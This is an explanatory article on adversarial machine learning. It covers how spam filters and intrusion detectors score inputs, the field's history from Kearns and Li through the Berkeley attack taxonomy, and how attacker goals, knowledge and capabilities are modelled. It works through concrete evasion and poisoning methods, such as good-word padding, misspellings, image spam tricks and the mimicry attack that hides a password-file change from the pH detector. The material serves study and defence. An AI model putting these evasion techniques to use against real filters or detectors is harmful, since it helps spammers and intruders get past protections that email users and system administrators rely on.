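# Adversarial machine learning: how the field began and how it simulates attackers

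## How a learned filter works and what an attacker can exploit

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of ways to build systems that withstand those attacks. The attackers include malware authors, network intruders, fraudsters, and spammers who reword their advertisements to get past email filters. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so breaking into the server that runs a model falls under ordinary computer security.

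The usual target is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a class using a rule learned from examples. In security work, the two classes are normally malicious and legitimate. An email spam filter is a convenient example because its inputs are plain text and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### Features, training data and errors

A spam filter first converts an email into features, which are measured properties such as whether a given word occurs in it. In the simplest design, each word in the vocabulary has its own feature, with the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, so word order has no influence. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The first is a sales pitch and the second sounds like a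 warning, but the filter cannot tell them apart because they contain the same words.

Finer features recover some of the lost information. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) describes a filter he wrote for his own mail, which at first treated every form of "free" as one word with a spam probability of 0.76. After he changed it to keep capital letters and record where in the message each word appeared, "free" in the body scored 0.65 and "FREE" in the subject line scored 0.9999. Gmail's spam classifier also improved when Google (2023) replaced the component that turns text into features. The detection rate rose by 38%, and the rate of wrongly blocked mail fell by 19.4%.

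The filter's rule comes from training data, which are messages already labelled correctly. Researchers then test the filter on test data, which are labelled messages not used in training. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, labelled by volunteer Hotmail users. After they dropped the rare features, just under 290,000 remained. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages sent to different users in the first eight days of May.

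A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Graham's filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in one month. Over a longer period, it blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate emails. He thought false positives were so much worse than false negatives that he treated each one as a bug to fix, and the miss rate as something to optimise.

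Most filters score each message and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate. Lowd and Meek set every filter's threshold to give 10% false positives before comparing the filters. Part of that 10%, which sounds high, comes from volunteers who mislabelled their mail.

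### How naive Bayes adds up the evidence

Naive Bayes, which Lowd and Meek call the most popular spam filter, is trained by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it computes its score from those counts. A word's log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. If a word occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. If the percentages are reversed, the log-odds is −2.1, and a word equally common in both gets zero.

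The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. Probabilities of independent events multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, which would make this term about −0.2, much smaller in size than the contribution of one telling word. Real language violates the independence assumption, since "credit" makes "card" more likely. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) nevertheless chose naive Bayes for *Adversarial Classification* because it is simple and fast and performs well in practice, including in spam detection.

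The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and Dalvi and colleagues derive it from numerical values for the possible outcomes. If correct decisions count as zero, and losing a legitimate message is nine times as bad as delivering a spam, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed nine to one, a probability of 0.9. Graham used the same threshold, and one of the four spams his filter missed scored 0.88.

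In general form, the filter blocks a message if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights (here the log-odds of the words) and T the threshold, which absorbs the term for the overall share of spam. If the features record only presence or absence, a missing word is also weak evidence, and a little algebra folds that into w and T as well. A classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold in this way is a linear classifier. With two features, the boundary between the classes is a straight line; with more, it is the equivalent flat surface in a higher dimension.

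Such a classifier learns negative weights without anyone intending it to. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, a textbook section from the Stanford NLP Group, gives the weights of a classifier that picks out news stories about interest rates. "Rate" has a weight of 0.67 and "discount" 0.46, but "dlrs" (dollars) has −0.71 and "world" −0.35, because those words point to stories about currencies. A document containing these four words scores 0.07, just above the threshold of zero, so it is classified as a story about interest rates. A spam filter learns negative weights in the same way, for words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

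### Getting past a toy filter

In the conference talk *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) shows what an attacker can do with this arithmetic. His toy filter has a threshold of zero, and the spam is a stock tip that urges the reader to start 2007 with a bang.

| Word | Weight | Original spam | Altered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| bang | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| portfolio | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| winner | +1 | 1 | 1 |
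| year | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| campus | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **6** | **−1** |

The original scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then writes "St4rt" and "b4ng" and adds the word "campus". The filter has no weight for either misspelling, so the score drops by three points, and "campus" lowers it by four more. The new score is 3 − 4 = −1, and the message passes, though a human reader still gets the same stock tip. Neither trick would have worked alone, because the misspellings leave a score of 3 and "campus" leaves a score of 2. Adding both "campus" and "university" to the original would also have brought the score to −1, without any misspellings.

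Linearity makes the attack easy to plan because each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the message contains. "Campus" is worth −4 in a stock tip, just as it is in a letter from a college. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore calculate the effect of any edits before sending anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that real spammers tend to use these same two tactics, disguising the spam-like content or adding content that does not suggest spam. Spam can also contain such helpful content by chance. Two of the four spams that Graham's filter missed got through because they happened to contain words that were frequent in his legitimate mail.

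Large negative weights are therefore a weakness that accuracy on test data does not reveal. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression), which is also linear but learns its weights by a different training method. At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam, but its weights were more extreme. Lowd and Meek scaled each filter's weights so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. On that scale, the most negative single weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. An attacker would thus need to add at least eight words to get that message past naive Bayes, but at least two to get it past the more accurate filter.

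### The assumption that future data resemble past data

Training on old mail helps with new mail only if the new mail resembles the old. Many learning methods formally assume that the training data and the data the classifier later processes come from the same probability distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. A common, stronger assumption is that the examples are also independent of one another, making them "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). If the assumption holds, the error rate on test data is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. Cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split their data into a part for training and a part for testing, also depends on it, so *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) rejects such procedures as a measure of how a classifier will perform under attack.

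Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker can break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. If the attacker sends unusual inputs, the new data no longer have the same distribution as the old data. An attacker can also find one input that the system gets wrong and send it repeatedly, so the examples are no longer independent. A filter that misses one spam in a thousand is excellent if spams arrive at random, but useless against a spammer who finds one that passes and sends only that.

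An attacker can evade a trained classifier by changing an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, or poison a classifier by changing its training data so that it learns the wrong rule. In a linear filter, evasion changes only x, while poisoning changes w or T. The spammer who added "campus" was evading the filter. To poison it, the same spammer might send its owner many obvious spam messages containing "university" and "campus", so that the next round of training would give those words positive weights and the filter would start blocking mail from real universities.

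*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) tests how much damage changes at the time of use can do, using a public collection of 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. A naive Bayes filter classified 89.1% of messages correctly when the data were clean and 77.4% after an attack. Labelling every message legitimate would score about 61%, so the attack removed roughly two fifths of the filter's gain over that baseline. Three other standard classifiers, including a neural network, also lost accuracy.

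### Ordinary drift and adversarial change

Data also change when nobody is attacking, which researchers call concept drift. Around the new year, the word "year" becomes more common in everyone's mail, so a weight learned in the summer goes out of date. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes the main remedy in that field. Experts periodically label a selection of new samples, and operators add these to the training set and retrain the classifier.

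Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for concept drift do not solve the adversarial problem. These methods let the process that generates the data change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". The seasonal rise of "year" would occur whichever filter a mail provider had installed, but the spammer added "campus" because this filter gave it a weight of −4. If training had given that weight to "invoice" instead, the spammer would have added "invoice". To capture this dependence, Dalvi and colleagues modelled classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary.

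Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, add two characteristics of adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, and the change is always meant to defeat the deployed classifier. They object that most drift-handling methods treat change as benign and fixable by updating the model, even though an attacker may also be trying to evade the drift detector. Retraining fails if attackers learn enough to imitate legitimate inputs perfectly, because the two classes then overlap in the existing features and no new weights can separate them, so the designers have to find new features. Because the attacker responds to the deployed model, the choice of model partly determines which changes will follow. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore propose designing classifiers that make later attacks easier to detect and recover from.

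In real data the two kinds of change are often mixed. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functionality, adaptation to different environments and obfuscation among the sources of drift in malware. Malware developers would add functions even if no detector existed, whereas obfuscation is at least partly a response to detectors, and a falling detection rate alone does not show which is the cause. Sometimes the attackers' procedure makes the cause clear. *Trident* cites research which found that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services such as VirusTotal and modify the code until no detector flags it.

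## How attacks on learned detectors became a research field

Research on deliberately corrupted training data began well before spam filters used machine learning. Several groups worked on attacks separately until 2006, when security researchers at Berkeley brought this work together.

### Malicious errors in learning theory

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is below a chosen target ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. The first version assumed that every example was genuine. Valiant dropped that assumption in 1985, and Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much corruption a learner can tolerate.

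In their setting, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. With probability β, an adversary supplies the example instead. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm. For all but trivial classes of rules, Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee the target error rate unless

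β < ε / (1 + ε)

The adversary's share must therefore stay below 1/11, or about 9.1%, for a target error of 10%, and below about 0.99% for a target error of 1%.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Both contain two unusual kinds of message, A and B. In one world A is spam and B is legitimate, and in the other the reverse is true. In each world, the unusual spam makes up 10% of genuine spam, and the unusual legitimate mail makes up 10% of genuine legitimate mail. The adversary supplies one example in eleven, always an A or a B with the wrong label. In both worlds, every eleven examples labelled spam then include, on average, nine ordinary spam messages, one A and one B. The examples labelled legitimate are split in the same way. More data therefore cannot help the learner choose between the two worlds, and if it chooses wrongly it will misclassify 10% of the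 genuine mail in each class.

Random mistakes do much less damage. If chance alone flips the labels, some efficient algorithms can tolerate any error rate below one half. Kearns and Li showed that a learner with a finite set of candidate rules can succeed against the malicious adversary when β is below ε/4, given enough data and time to search them all. The limit is therefore within a small constant factor of the error rate a learner can tolerate.

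Kearns and Li modelled the source of errors as an adversary to avoid assuming that errors are well behaved, not because of security concerns. They mention an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors. Theorists still work on the model, as the title of *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) indicates.

### Fake fingers and disguised intrusions

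In 2002 two groups of security researchers took the attacker's role against real detection systems. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) made artificial fingers out of gelatin. They made the moulds by pressing live fingers into them or by processing images of prints left on surfaces such as glass. The 11 fingerprint devices they tested, which had optical or capacitive sensors, accepted the fakes at extremely high rates. Manufacturers usually did not say whether their products had any protection against fake fingers, and few people had published security tests.

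In their survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2018) count this experiment among its forerunners. The connection is fairly loose, since gelatin fingers exploit the limits of what a sensor can measure and would work even if the device had learned nothing from data.

The other target, a program called pH, did learn from data. Wagner and Soto (2002) attacked it in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. pH watches other programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or sending data. During training, it in essence records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal operation. Afterwards, it treats unfamiliar runs as signs of an intrusion and slows the program down.

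Wagner and Soto trained the detector pH on a file server over two days and then took an existing attack script for that server. The script makes 15 system calls, and pH detected it in its original form. They described the call sequences that pH would accept as one finite-state machine and the sequences that would do the damage as another, then had a program search for a sequence that belonged to both. The attacker could pad the attack with harmless calls, such as opening a file and closing it again.

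The first search found nothing, because three of the calls the script needed could not be reached through the normal behaviour pH had recorded. Wagner and Soto then replaced the script's actions with eight calls that add a hidden administrator account to the password file. The search returned a sequence of about 135 calls that would trigger no mismatches, with the eight harmful ones scattered through it. They named this a mimicry attack. The work took a few hours once they had the software.

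They acknowledged that they had not turned the sequence into a working attack script, and that they had tested only one server program, on one operating system, against the only detector whose source code they could obtain. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached similar conclusions in the same year, using different methods.

Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, because the code of any popular product will eventually leak. Cryptographers already made the same assumption and expected anyone who designed ciphers to be good at breaking them. Wagner and Soto wanted intrusion detection to have the same "adversarial scholarship".

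### Spammers against statistical filters

Unlike these experiments, spam involved a large population of real attackers. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) argued for filters that learn word probabilities, and wrote that anyone proposing a filter must say how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how it worked. He answered that they would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which is difficult for a sales pitch and would be harder still if each user trained a personal filter. For example, Graham received many emails about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so a filter trained on his mail would treat the word as strong evidence that a message was legitimate.

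Readers soon looked for ways around Bayesian spam filters. In September 2002, guybar (2002) asked in *Bayesian Spam avoidance possible hole ?*, on the Linux news site LWN, what would stop spammers from attaching a serious article after the advertisement. Within a year spammers were doing so. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spam was being padded with book extracts, news stories and random dictionary words, but his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. The added articles did not look much like either spam or his own mail, so they hardly changed the filter's score.

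Once a filter has trained on a misspelling, such as "St4rt" in the toy example, the misspelling counts as evidence of spam. Graham's filter gave "V1agra" a spam probability of 0.9998, higher than the 0.9848 it gave "Viagra", because no legitimate correspondent writes "V1agra".

Systematic tests of such attacks were still rare in 2004, when Wittel and Wu published *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They observed that most tricks interfered with how a filter reads a message, for example by splitting words or encoding the text, and that few targeted the statistics themselves. They tried a stronger version of word padding on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on mail drawn from 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They took one very short spam that both filters caught and added 10 to 400 words, either at random from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. They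 made 1,000 altered copies for each number of words.

SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. Its verdicts on the altered copies were as follows:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
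| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Common words were far more efficient because they are more likely to have appeared in the legitimate training mail. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 copies still passed as legitimate.

CRM114 caught every copy in every condition, and common words raised its median spam score. Wittel and Wu suspected that the padding happened to contain word sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. This is plausible because the filter looks at patterns of several words, and words drawn at random do not form normal phrases. Dictionary words worked against SpamBayes, although John Graham-Cumming, who wrote anti-spam software, had found them useless in an earlier test. Wittel and Wu attributed the difference to the training mail or the way the filters compute scores. They had tested only one starting message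 and two filters, so they could not say how often the attack would work in general, and they called for larger tests.

### Image spam

Spammers could also put the advertisement in a picture, leaving a text filter no words to analyze. This trick dates back to at least January 2003, when it became the first entry in Graham-Cumming's public catalogue of spammers' tricks, as he notes in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006). Biggio and Roli give the later date of 2005, when the volume of image spam increased. According to the security company IronPort, image spam grew from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later.

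Filter developers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from a picture, and with hashing, which reduces an image file to a short code so that filters can recognise copies. Spammers then drew random lines through the text to confuse OCR and scattered random pixels over the background to give each copy a different hash. They also cut images into rectangles that the recipient's email program reassembled. In August 2006 they turned to animated images that showed the real message for minutes and frames of random noise for milliseconds. Later versions split the text between two frames, neither readable alone, so the developers of one OCR tool merged the frames before reading them.

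Spammers had to keep the text in their images readable to people. Some tried fonts that OCR could not decipher, but people could hardly read them either, and spammers abandoned the tactic. Heavy disguise also gave filters new features to detect. Graham-Cumming reports that by late 2006 anti-spam companies were catching image spam partly by its colour palette, compression ratio and any animation.

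Image spam declined in 2007. Securelist's *Technical Tactics*, from Kaspersky, puts its share at 33% in January and 25.7% in March, and Securelist's *Spam evolution* (2007) reports 18.8% for June. Another company, Marshal, measured a peak of 40% in the first quarter and 15.6% in the week ending 20 May, according to techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007). Both companies suggested better filters as a likely reason. They sold filters, so they had an interest in that explanation, but the spammers' behaviour supports it, since by the second quarter they were moving their pictures into PDF attachments.

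Academic publishing was slow by comparison. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) proposed using OCR on attached images. They submitted the paper in March 2006, and by the time it appeared in December, spammers had spent most of a year working against OCR. Their group at the University of Cagliari in Italy later studied more general questions. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Roli, 2011) presents image spam as one instance of filtering content in adversarial environments. Cagliari became one of the main centres of the field, and Biggio works there.

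### From adversarial classification to adversarial machine learning

Filter developers dealt with tricks as they appeared, but data mining researchers wanted a theory that would also cover tricks nobody had yet seen. They gave the subject its first two names. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington used "adversarial classification" for their game, in which both sides have costs. *Adversarial Learning*, a 2005 paper by Lowd, from the same university, and Meek, of Microsoft Research, treats the attacker as another learner, who studies a classifier to find the lowest-cost input that gets past it. Both papers appeared at KDD, the main data mining conference. They made the subject more precise by giving each change a numerical cost, which lets researchers look for the best possible attack and prove results about it.

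The counterpart in security research came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Wagner and Soto had also worked. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, presented at a security conference in Taipei in March 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) offered a general classification of attacks on learning systems, with intrusion detection as the running example. They also connected lines of research that had developed separately. They discuss Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, Wittel and Wu, Graham-Cumming, and Kearns and Li, whose paper they call the earliest theoretical work they know of on learning in the presence of an adversary.

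The researchers took from security research the habit of stating what the attacker knows. They assumed that the learning algorithm is public, "as a standard security practice". This follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

It is hard to say what the key would be for a learned classifier. The training data are one candidate, but Barreno and colleagues doubted that keeping them secret would help much, since an attacker who knows the task can guess much of the data. A secret list of features seemed realistic only for systems with few installations. An attacker can also test inputs against any public copy of a detector before using them elsewhere. Graham's personal filter, with "Lisp" as its password, comes closer to having a key. But compared with a shared filter, one trained on a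 single person's mail has less data to learn from and meets new kinds of attack later.

Barreno and colleagues called their proposed defences speculative. They left large questions open, including whether game theory could help online learning systems avoid arms races and whether anyone could measure security well enough to compare algorithms. Over the next few years, the Berkeley group tested attacks on existing systems, including the SpamBayes filter and a detector of abnormal traffic in large networks.

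The field's lasting name came out of this project. In 2010 the Berkeley professor J. D. Tygar gave an invited talk on "adversarial machine learning", and Huang and colleagues expanded it into their 2011 paper of that title. They called the subject "an emerging field of study" and defined it as the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent. They did not claim to have coined the phrase, and others may have used it before. By then the paper's five authors had spread out across Berkeley, Intel, Microsoft Research and the University of Tübingen in Germany.

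### Conferences, workshops and books

Much of the early work on spam appeared at meetings for practitioners. Graham-Cumming described an attack on an adaptive filter at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, and that November he gave a talk to system administrators, *What Spammers Are Doing to Get Around Bayesian Filtering*. The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) first met in 2004, and its programme included Wittel and Wu's paper. Lowd and Meek presented their study of good word attacks there a year later.

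In 2007 the NIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, hosted a workshop on "Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security". The workshop brought together researchers from machine learning and computer security, according to a survey of the field's first twenty years by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026). A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed in 2010.

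The longest-running meeting has been AISec, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, where Tygar gave his talk. Its fourth edition took place in Chicago on 21 October 2011 and its tenth in 2017, so if it met every year, the first was in 2008. Biggio's date of 2004–2006 is too early. The workshop on machine learning methods for computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, took place in September 2012, though surveys tend to give 2013, the year its report came out.

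The field therefore had a name, a classification of attacks and a yearly workshop before 2014. Some later authors date its start to that year because of work on deep networks. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Murat Kantarcioglu published the book *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2018. Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, who had written the 2011 paper with a fifth author, published another book with the same title in 2019.

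## Describing an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability

An attacker model, also called a threat model, is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. If the assumptions are precise enough, a researcher can compute the best attack that fits them without waiting for a real attacker to find it.

Whether a classifier is secure depends on these assumptions. A spammer who knows every weight in the toy filter can't get the stock tip past it by changing only one word, but can by changing two.

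Biggio and Roli recommend that before deploying a classifier, designers model the likely attackers, simulate their attacks, add countermeasures where needed and repeat the process. The developers of image spam filters, by contrast, mostly responded to each trick after spammers had started using it.

### The Berkeley classification

Much of the vocabulary for attacker models comes from the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks by influence, specificity and security violation.

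Influence describes whether an attack affects training. A causative attack does so by changing the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the classifier or analyses it offline. Most researchers now call these poisoning and evasion, although "exploratory" is a little broader because it also covers probing a classifier only to learn about it.

Specificity is a continuous scale. At the targeted end, the attacker cares about one input or a small set, such as a particular break-in program. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker will accept any error of a broad kind, such as any false negative.

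The security violation is the kind of damage an attack does. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes unusable.

If each property has two values, there are eight possible combinations. Four attacks that Huang and colleagues discuss fit in as follows, though the targeted label for the first two depends on the attacker having one particular message or worm to deliver:

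| Attack | Influence | Specificity | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good words: a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to an advertisement | Exploratory | Targeted | Integrity |
| Red herring: a worm carries decoy features while a detector learns to recognise it, then drops them | Causative | Targeted | Integrity |
| Dictionary: an attacker sends spam containing a huge list of words, so that the retrained filter distrusts ordinary language | Causative | Indiscriminate | Availability |
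| Focused: an attacker sends spam containing the likely words of one expected email, so that the retrained filter blocks it | Causative | Targeted | Availability |

Spammers' known attacks on working filters are mostly exploratory integrity attacks. Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might instead want a filter to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing legitimate messages may switch the filter off and then see all the spam. A dishonest business owner might want a competitor's filter to block incoming orders.

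The 2006 classification had no category for stealing information, although Barreno and colleagues noted that knowing a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential facts about its training data. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation in 2011. In a privacy attack, the classifier may still label every input correctly, but its answers reveal information about the people whose data trained it.

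The term "targeted" has since acquired a second meaning. In work on deep networks, a targeted attack is often one that makes the model choose a particular wrong class, such as "cup" for a detergent bottle. Biggio and Roli call this error specificity and keep it separate from which inputs the attacker cares about. The distinction hardly matters for a spam filter, which can only misclassify spam as legitimate mail.

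### Attack and defence as a sequence of moves

The classification names kinds of attack but does not state who acts when. Huang and colleagues supplied the order by describing a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker, who may know that algorithm, chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data, on which the classifier will have to perform.
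3. The defender trains a classifier on the training data, including whatever the attacker has done to them.
4. The classifier labels the evaluation data, again including the attacker's changes, and the players compare its answers with the true labels.

The defender moves before the attacker and commits to an algorithm rather than a finished set of weights. Step 3 produces the weights, so in a causative attack the attacker can influence them. The defender therefore needs an algorithm that produces accurate classifiers however the attacker corrupts the training data.

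The three properties from 2006 are settings in this game. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use the first procedure. The violation determines which errors count in step 4. An integrity attacker wants false negatives, and an availability attacker also wants false positives. Specificity determines whether the attacker wants errors on a few evaluation inputs or on a broad range of them.

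An attacker can also coordinate the two procedures, and the red herring attack depends on this. It targeted Polygraph, a detector that learned signatures that matched only when every feature was present. Decoy features in the training data became part of the signature, and the worm later spread without them, so the signature no longer matched.

The game has one round of training, whereas many security systems retrain periodically. Barreno and colleagues had already pointed out that a system that keeps learning lets an attacker influence each change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. With retraining, the outcome depends partly on how the defender reuses old data, and Huang and colleagues left secure retraining as an open problem.

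### What the attacker can change

An attacker with unlimited control over all the data would always win, so a useful model has to limit that control. Huang and colleagues describe two common ways to do this.

In the insertion model, the attacker controls a small number of data points and can make them anything. This model suits spam, because a spammer can write any message but can add only a limited number to a victim's training mail. Researchers measure the strength of such an attack by the number or share of inserted messages. Kearns and Li studied an early case, malicious errors, in which an adversary supplies a fraction β of the examples and chooses them freely.

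In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree. This model suits attacks on a detector that watches traffic volumes in a large network. Each data point describes one period of time, so the attacker cannot add new ones. The attacker also cannot fully control the value of a data point, because it includes everyone else's traffic. The attacker can, however, send additional traffic, and the amount sent is the natural measure of the attacker's strength.

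The features a system uses also affect what an attacker can achieve. In the spam filter that Huang and colleagues studied, each feature records only whether a word is present, so none can take an extreme value, but one email can contain thousands of words and influence all of their scores at once. Their traffic detector had only 54 features, one for each link in the network, but each was a number that could become very large, so an attacker could do a lot of damage through a few of them.

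The application also limits what an attacker can do. The sender of an email controls its text but not its arrival time or the routing information that mail servers add. For the traffic detector, Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not exceed the capacity of a link, delay or discard other people's traffic, or falsify the measurements.

Assumptions about an attacker's influence over labels also need care. A personal spam filter learns from labels provided by its owner, who has no reason to sabotage it. An attacker would find it hard to trick the owner into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to get the owner to mark a strange-looking legitimate message as spam. Huang and colleagues therefore rejected integrity attacks that needed mislabelled spam as unrealistic and studied availability attacks instead. They noted that webmail is different because many of the people who label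 messages may be malicious.

### What the attacker knows

Assumptions about what an attacker knows usually start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule for ciphers. Huang and colleagues apply a more flexible form of it to learning systems, in which security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because such security fails as soon as the secret is out.

The opposite error is to assume that the attacker knows everything. An attacker with the algorithm, the features and all the training data can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model may be "overly pessimistic". A designer who relied on it alone might abandon a filter that no actual spammer could defeat, or accept more false positives for unnecessary protection.

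They therefore consider each piece of knowledge separately. Like Barreno and colleagues, they treat the algorithm as public. They doubt that many features can stay hidden, since an attacker can often approximate even specially constructed ones. They are more hopeful about keeping the training data secret, because organisations usually protect user data anyway, though a spammer can still add to it by sending mail.

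Researchers can also measure how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker by simulating several attackers who know different things. In a study of network traffic, Huang and colleagues compared an attacker who knew nothing about the current traffic, one who could see the volume at a single entry point, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but the researchers included the third case to find the limits of the attack method.

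Biggio and Roli give the same idea a formal notation. They write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the parameters that training produced, such as the weights of a linear filter. The common settings differ in which components the attacker has and which the attacker must replace with an estimate:

| Setting | Data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Parameters w |
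|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Gray-box, surrogate data | estimated | known | known | estimated |
| Gray-box, surrogate learner | estimated | known | estimated | estimated |
| Black-box | estimated | estimated | estimated | estimated |

In gray-box settings, the attacker collects data from a similar source, may label it by observing the target's decisions, and trains a surrogate model on it. A spammer, for example, could train a filter on public email archives, find words that lower its spam scores, and hope that the same words lower the target's scores. White-box attacks are mainly used to test the worst case.

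Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the classifier. The attacker at least knows what it is for, and hence roughly what it was trained on, and must also have some idea of which changes could affect the features. Some malware detectors, for example, run a program and observe its behaviour. Adding code that never executes will not affect such a detector, so the attacker has to find out what kind of features it uses. This is easier with images, since anyone can guess that the inputs are pixels.

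### The attack as an optimisation problem

With goal, knowledge and capability specified, the attack becomes a problem that a computer can try to solve. The attacker starts with some attack data, D₀, which might be a single spam message. Biggio and Roli represent capability as a set Φ(D₀), containing every version of those data that the attacker is able to produce. The goal becomes an objective function G(D′, θ), a number that is higher the better the version D′ serves the attacker, given the knowledge θ. The optimal attack is the version with the highest value:

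D* = arg max G(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D₀)

In the toy example, D₀ is the stock tip, θ includes the weights, and G can be the message's score with its sign reversed, so that a lower spam score is better for the spammer. If Φ contains every version that differs from the original by at most a given number of words, the solutions are:

| Changes allowed | Best changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
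| 0 | none | 6 | blocked |
| 1 | add "campus" | 2 | blocked |
| 2 | also add "university" | −1 | delivered |
| 3 | also misspell "start" | −3 | delivered |

Solving this problem only requires sorting the possible changes by their effect on the score and taking those with the largest effect first. Repeating the calculation over many messages for increasingly large sets Φ gives a security evaluation curve.

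The insertion and alteration models define Φ differently. In the insertion model, Φ contains every possible collection of up to, say, 100 messages. In the alteration model, it contains every version of the data whose total change stays below a limit.

For evasion of a classifier with several classes, Biggio and Roli use a more specific objective. Let s_c(x) be the classifier's score for class c on input x, and let k be the true class. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that makes

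(highest s_c(x′) among the wrong classes) − s_k(x′)

as large as possible. A positive value means that a wrong class has overtaken the right one. To force a particular error, the attacker instead maximises the score of the chosen wrong class relative to the best of the others.

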